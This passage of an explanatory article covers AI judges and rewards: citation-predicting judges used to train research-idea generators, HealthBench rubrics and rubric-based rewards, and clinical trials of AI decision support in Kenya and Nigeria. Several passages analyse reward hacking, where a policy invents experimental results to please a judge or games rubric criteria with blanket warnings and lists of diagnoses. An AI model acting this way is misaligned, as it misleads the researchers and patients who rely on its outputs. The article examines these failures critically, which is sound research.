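| Citations, 1,000 pairs from the main collection | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, 904 pairs from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, the 194 of these from September to December | 69.6% | 81.4% |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention in news and social media | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, 160 pairs of biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |

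OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% on the main test. The trained judge did better by 11 pairs in 1,000, which could easily be chance, but the judge is much smaller than one would expect for a model that performs at this level.

Memory probably helped the judge on the main test. In one published example, the judge chose a 2015 paper on quantum algorithms partly because its method "is cited in thousands of papers", which nobody could have known in 2015. But the judge did almost as well on papers from September to December 2025, which it could not have remembered because Alibaba had released the underlying model in July. It had therefore learned something about which new papers people will cite.

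### From judging papers to proposing ideas

Tong and colleagues next used a smaller judge, with 4 billion parameters, to reward a model that proposes research ideas. The model reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes titles and abstracts for eight possible follow-ups. The judge compares all 28 pairs, and each idea's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins, so an idea with five wins earns 0.71.

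To evaluate the ideas, the researchers asked GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro which of two proposals would receive more citations, and took the majority answer. The trained 30-billion-parameter model beat its original version 81.5% of the time. When an untrained judge supplied the reward instead, the model still won 73.0% of the time. Two equally good models would each win half the time, so most of the gain came from optimising for a language model's opinion, and the citation data added less.

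The generated abstracts describe experiments and report improvements, but nobody carried out the ideas. The three evaluators together chose the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time, but those abstracts described work that people had done. A claim of better results in a real paper may depend on months of work, while a model can write one without running an experiment. Adding such claims is therefore an obvious way for the policy to exploit the judge, though the original model made them too.

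Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, similarly argue that the judge of Tong and colleagues may rely on surface cues, such as how an abstract describes its results or whether its topic is popular. They instead had a language model extract a research goal and an idea from each paper, leaving out the results. Their reward model learned to sort these ideas into five levels of citations per year. It chose the right level 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.

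They then trained an idea generator first to imitate the extracted ideas and then to earn the reward. Three judges compared its ideas with a real paper's idea for the same goal. The table shows how often each judge called the generated idea impactful.

| Judge | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 27.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% | 59.5% | 81.8% |
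| GPT-5.1 | 3.5% | 4.8% | 19.9% |

All three judges ranked the final model first, but they disagreed so much about how many of its ideas were good that the percentages mean little on their own. Leaving out results did not fully stop the model from inventing them. In the published example, its idea for detecting fake faces claims state-of-the-art performance on two datasets.

*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) gives a reason to doubt language models as judges of research ideas. Jiang had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 ideas using a literature search limited to papers from before June 2023, and another 100 without a search. He then looked for similar papers among 27,589 published between June 2023 and December 2025, and scored each idea by the citations and venue of its best match. The ideas written with a search averaged 0.297, and the others 0.119. A language-model judge rated the two groups almost equally,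 at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the ideas written with a search, those the judge considered more novel tended to score lower against later papers.

The difference between the groups may partly reflect leakage. The model's knowledge extends to December 2023, six months past the literature search's cutoff. Its training data could therefore include papers from those months that it was supposed to predict, although Jiang describes the six months as a safety margin.

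### What a citation count measures

Researchers often cite a paper because they used it, so citations are some evidence of usefulness. But researchers also cite papers to criticise them, or because everyone else in the field does. Well-cited papers are also easier to find, which brings them more citations, much as visible votes influence later voters on a forum.

This process can produce large differences between equally good papers. Suppose two papers start with no citations, and each new citation goes to one of them with probability proportional to its existing citations plus one. After 100 citations, every split from 0–100 to 100–0 is equally likely. About 83% of these splits are uneven enough that Tong and colleagues would include the pair and label one paper as better.

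Luck of this kind cannot explain the judge's accuracy, because an abstract does not reveal which paper got lucky. Fashion and fame are more of a problem because a judge can detect them. The judge correctly chose Google's report on Gemini 2.5 over a tool for extracting information from documents, citing the report's "brand power" among its reasons. It also correctly preferred a paper on training language models to one on formal verification, partly because language model training was trending.

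Tong and colleagues tested whether fame explained the gains by using pairs of papers linked to the same computer scientist and published in the same quarter and field. In a separate test, they matched papers more closely by topic. Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points in these tests, so the judge had learned more than which authors or broad topics are popular. However, a well-known product can still give one of an author's papers an advantage over another.

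Field size affects the two reward methods differently. Tong and colleagues compare papers within a narrow field. Kale and colleagues apply the same thresholds across computer science and related work, with the top level starting at 40 citations a year. In a speciality that produces only 30 papers a year, a paper cited by all of them would still miss that level unless people in other fields cited it too. Training on this reward may therefore push a model's ideas towards crowded subjects, as far as the research goal allows.

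### Predicting a result and causing one

Even a perfect predictor of citations could give bad advice about what to research. The laptop fan shows why. Suppose half of all rattling fans have a mild fault, and 55% of these fall silent without treatment. The other half have a severe fault, and only 5% of these fall silent. If only the owners of severely faulty fans go to a repair shop, and the shop fixes 40% of them, the records will show this:

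| What the owner did | Fans that fell silent |
|---|---|
| Went to the shop | 40% |
| Stayed at home | 55% |

A forecaster should predict a worse result for someone who goes to the shop. But advising people who need the repair to stay at home would reduce their chance of a silent fan from 40% to 5%. A forecaster predicts what usually happens to people who make a choice, while an adviser has to consider what would happen if the same person chose differently.

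The same difference applies when a citation judge becomes a reward. An abstract that reports a large improvement may attract citations because the method works, but claiming a large improvement for another method does not make that method work. A fashionable topic may also stop predicting high citation counts once many people choose it for that reason, just as clicks can stop predicting purchases. If 100 papers on the topic share 3,000 citations, they average 30 each, but if 300 papers share them, they average 10.

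Matching ideas to later papers has a related weakness. If an idea closely resembles a paper published a year later, the model has correctly predicted the direction of research. But the work happened without the model's help, so the idea might have saved a year at most. An idea nobody else would have pursued could be worth much more, and Jiang's method would usually give it zero. He acknowledges that the method favours conformity.

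Citation rewards can also change the record they are supposed to predict. Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, trained a model to rate papers from 1 to 10 according to their future citations. For a paper with c citations and a rating of r, the reward is

10 − 1.8 · |r − min(10, c/5)|

with a bonus of 4 if the paper has more than 150 citations and the model rates it at least 7. A paper with 30 citations has a target of 6, so a rating of 6 earns 10 and a rating of 8 earns 6.4.

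They tested the model on the 1,000 most-cited papers that a conference had rejected and another venue later published. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.776 with citations, compared with 0.492 for human reviewers. The model was trained for exactly this task, while reviewers also assess other things, such as whether the evidence supports the claims. Authors may also have improved their papers after rejection.

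Rasool and colleagues propose the ratings as an extra signal for editors. If editors followed them, a high rating could get a paper into a more visible venue, where more people would read and cite it. The citations would seem to confirm the rating even if the paper was no better than one the editors had turned down. Ratings used this way would routinely influence the outcomes they predict, which election forecasts rarely do.

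To find out whether citation training produces better ideas, researchers could randomly assign proposals from the trained and untrained models to research groups, then have experts assess the completed work without knowing which model proposed it. Tong and colleagues suggest carrying out some of their model's ideas as future work. A randomized trial would cost far more than asking three language models, but it would also show which ideas fail when someone tries them.

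## Health advice, physicians' rubrics and patients' results

The results of health advice are private and often slow to appear. No public record shows, for example, whether someone's chest pain went away after they followed a chatbot's advice. Most people with minor illnesses also recover whatever anyone tells them. Developers therefore ask physicians to write a rubric in advance, which lists the criteria for a good answer and assigns points to each. A language model can then use the rubric to grade new answers without a physician.

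### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of health advice, in May 2025. TechRound reports that the company worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries on 5,000 conversations, each ending with a question for the model to answer. The conversations are simulated. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, some were generated automatically and others came from people probing models for weaknesses. Doctors wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with about ten criteria on average and 48,562 in total. National Law Review's *HealthBench* lists themes that include emergency referrals, seeking missing context and responding under uncertainty.

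A criterion can add up to 10 points or, if it describes a harmful mistake, subtract points. GPT-4.1 decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is

(points earned − penalties) / highest possible number of points

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a rubric of the same kind, although a language model wrote it from a reference answer. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table applies the HealthBench formula to three invented answers.

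| Criterion | Points | 150 mEq, with reasons | 150 mEq, no reasons | 780 mEq, with the patient's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Explains why to correct only partially | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shows the calculation, then the safer dose | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
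| Interprets the base deficit | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails to mention the risk of overcorrection | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Score out of 22 | | 17 (0.77) | 4 (0.18) | 7 (0.32) |

The best answer scores highest, but the third answer outscores the second even though it recommends five times the safe dose. Because the points are added up, correct working can offset a dangerous conclusion. An extra penalty of 5 points for recommending the full dose would reverse the order, but whoever writes the rubric has to foresee the mistake.

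The grader can also be wrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. That may be a low standard. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) had pairs of physicians from OpenAI's panel judge whether the notes from a clinic visit contained an error. The pairs' agreement scores were between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on HealthBench may be better, because checking one criterion is easier than judging a whole visit.

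In April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher on HealthBench than answers written by physicians. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) also reports that performance doubled between GPT-4o and o3. These results are too old to show how well current models perform. They also do not show that a patient would have been better off with o3 than with a doctor, because a busy physician who writes two sound sentences will miss many of the ten criteria, as the second answer in the table does.

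### Turning a rubric into a reward

A rubric score is already a number, so it can serve as a reward. Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, define the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = Σ wⱼcⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if a judge decides that the answer meets it and 0 if not. With a single criterion, such as whether a program passes its tests, the formula gives an ordinary verifiable reward. The researchers also showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for one rating from 1 to 10, which worked better than adding up fixed weights.

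They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small base model from Alibaba. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, GPT-4o-mini judged them, and training favoured the answers with the highest rewards. In one experiment, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
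| Judge's rating, with a rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge's rating, with a rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Judge's rating, with a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and the two together added 12. Rubrics written by people did no better than those a model derived from good answers, which suggests that developers could save much of the physicians' time, though they would still need the good answers.

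In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the HealthBench answers. GPQA-Diamond is a fairer check because it is a science test with fixed answers. Training with rubrics outperformed training on the judge's rating alone by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

The criteria that penalise mistakes are the ones most worth keeping in medicine, but they had no measurable effect. Models trained with and without them both scored 37.2%, and dropping the labels that mark some criteria as more important raised the score to 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that a language model is bad at anticipating which errors matter most.

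A policy could also learn to meet criteria without giving better advice. It could easily warn about overcorrection in every answer that mentions a dose. It could also name several possible diagnoses, which would make the answer more likely to include the one in the rubric but leave the patient to work out which to believe. Specific criteria make such tricks harder than a general rating does, but the judge still has to notice them.

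Researchers have since extended the method. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work that used automatic checks for questions with known answers and rubrics for open-ended ones, and got better results than with either method alone. Other work uses rubrics to penalise bad reasoning behind correct mathematical answers, a form of process supervision. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, apply experts' criteria to agents. Gunjal and colleagues had suggested a curriculum that rewards essential facts first and subtler qualities later, and *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) also combines rubrics with a curriculum.

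### What people do with a good answer

A high-scoring answer helps only if the person describes the problem well enough to get it, then understands it and acts on it. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that tested these steps with 1,298 people in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do next, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. Some used a chatbot, while a control group used whatever they liked, such as a search engine.

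The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* reports that the three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, identified the conditions in 94.9% of cases when no participant was involved. People using those models identified relevant conditions in only about a third of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44%, according to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*. The identification rate was thus some 60 percentage points lower when people used the models, and they did no better than the control group.

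Bean and colleagues found three causes:

- People often did not know what information the model needed.
- Small changes in how they put a question led to very different answers.
- Answers often mixed good and bad recommendations, and people could not tell them apart.

Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026) adds that some participants simply ignored the advice.

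HealthBench partly addresses the first problem by giving credit to a model that asks for missing context. But its conversations stop at the model's answer, so it cannot show whether the user would have understood the model's question or answered it correctly. Each rubric also applies to one fixed wording of the user's question. Adding up points can hide the third problem, because an answer with five good recommendations and one bad one may still score well.

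The participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache can feel symptoms that a written scenario leaves out. Newer models may also be better at asking questions. The trial is still strong evidence that a model's accuracy when tested alone can be a very poor estimate of how well people do when they use it.

### An assistant for clinicians in Kenya

People with medical training might know what to ask a language model. At Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, most patients see clinical officers, who have completed three years of study and a year of supervised practice. Penda built AI Consult, a tool that sends the officers' notes to GPT-4o during a visit but leaves every decision to them. Green means no concern, yellow means optional advice, and red means a warning that the officer has to acknowledge.

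Korom and colleagues, from Penda and OpenAI, studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given half the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. A panel of 108 physicians judged the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had it, and GPT-4.1 also judged the notes. The table shows how much lower the error rates were with the tool after the first month.

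| Type of error | Reduction, judged by physicians | 95% interval | Reduction, judged by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% | 46.5% |
| Ordering tests | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% | 9.9% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% | 19.4% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% | 21.5% |

The tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in one in 14. Much of the work was getting clinicians to use the advice. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could have been chance. Penda then fixed delays in the software, coached clinicians and told them how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues.

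GPT-4.1's ratings showed much larger improvements in history-taking and treatment than the physicians' ratings did. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Clinicians had revised their notes to meet one language model's standards, and another model then graded the notes.

Patients reported no clear difference. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients (p = 0.234). About 60% of patients gave no answer, and the study was too small to detect a difference of that size. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its employees helped write the paper.

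### The randomised trial of 2026

A larger group of institutions then ran a trial designed around patients' results, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, including death and symptoms that did not clear up.

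Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports the adjusted figure as a 23% decrease in treatment failures. Given the trial's results, a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible.

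A panel again preferred the notes written with the tool. The odds that the panel found the treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher with the tool. Patients in both groups were equally satisfied, and antibiotic use and diagnoses of high blood pressure did not clearly change.

Clinicians often followed the advice only partly or not at all, which may explain part of the gap. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered about 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6%. Clinicians in this trial were offered no extra incentives to use the tool, and better uptake might have produced a larger effect.

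### Better notes and better care

The Kenyan reviewers judged clinicians' notes without seeing the patients. A tool that prompts a clinician to write a fuller, more consistent note will improve such ratings even if it misreads the patient's condition. In the working paper *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested this at two clinics in Nigeria.

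Community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic examined each patient independently. In the 491 cases where the research team had correctly randomised the order of the two plans, the physician compared them without knowing which was revised.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and overwhelmingly found the feedback helpful. Academic physicians who read the notes afterwards also preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. The feedback led workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add tests for urinary infections and anaemia that came back negative. It did not significantly increase the number of cases found.

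The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Its advice on tests and prescriptions was about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were barely better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Giving the model the symptoms that the physician had recorded improved its advice, but closed only a small part of the gap.

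The laboratory results agree with the on-site physicians' assessments, which matters because the physicians can be wrong and a plan that differs from theirs may still be good. Together, these findings are the strongest evidence here that experts who grade text can approve of a change that does not help the patient, because the note leaves out what the health worker missed. A rubric for a chatbot's answer has the same limitation.

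These studies show how much the grades given to a model's text can differ from patients' results. They do not measure what rubric training adds, because none of them compared a model trained on rubrics with one trained another way.

### Why developers do not reward recovery

Rewarding a model when patients get better would be very slow, which is a strong practical reason to grade its advice instead. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The rule of thumb used earlier for advertisements gives a similar answer. If 2% of treatments fail and better advice would cut that to 1.8%, detecting the change would take about 78,000 patients in each group. About 770 rated visits in each group would be enough to detect the reduction in treatment errors that Penda's reviewers found.

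A reward based on 14-day results would also miss many benefits. WEMU describes a four-month-old boy at a Penda clinic with a fever and a stuffy nose. The tool prompted the clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a sign of a congenital defect, which a specialist confirmed. If she had diagnosed a cold and sent him home, he might well have seemed better two weeks later, and the reward would then have been the same as for finding the defect.

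Results that arrive quickly can still mislead. Korom and colleagues found that patients sought care outside Penda after 12.3% of visits in which the clinician gave only appropriate medicines, but after 7.9% of visits in which some were inappropriate. Patients in the second group may have been content because they got the drugs they wanted. A reward for keeping patients from going elsewhere would therefore favour unnecessary prescriptions, much as a reward for hearts favoured goodbyes.

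Patients' raw outcomes are confounded by how sick they were to begin with. People whom a chatbot sends to hospital are sicker than those it tells to rest, so a model rewarded only for recovery could learn to send fewer people to hospital. Assigning advice at random would avoid this, but it raises an ethical problem.

Reinforcement learning requires some failed attempts, which are harmless when a coding agent writes broken patches but could kill someone when a model gives bad answers about chest pain. For this reason, Abaluck and colleagues did not let the model's feedback influence real treatment, so they could not measure its effect on recovery. Penda tested its tool on real patients, but only after a safety audit, with ethical approval and with clinicians in control. In both Kenyan studies, the model gave advice without learning from the results, so no patient received a deliberately exploratory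 answer.

Consent and follow-up also limit the data. In Korom and colleagues' study, patients had agreed to the use of their records in 78% of eligible visits. After further exclusions and unanswered calls, the researchers had patients' own reports for about 29%. A reward based on these data would leave out people who are too ill to answer the phone or have moved to another clinic.

Simulating consequences puts nobody at risk, but the simulator would have to predict how a frightened person reads an answer. Borrowing the design of the Oxford trial is a more promising compromise. Doctors know the right action in each scenario, so a developer could reward a chatbot when a volunteer who has talked to it chooses that action. The result arrives within minutes, and no patient is at risk. Volunteers cost more than a language-model grader, and developers can't learn from a written scenario whether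 someone recovers. But a model trained this way would have to find out what the volunteer hadn't mentioned and explain what to do in words they could follow.
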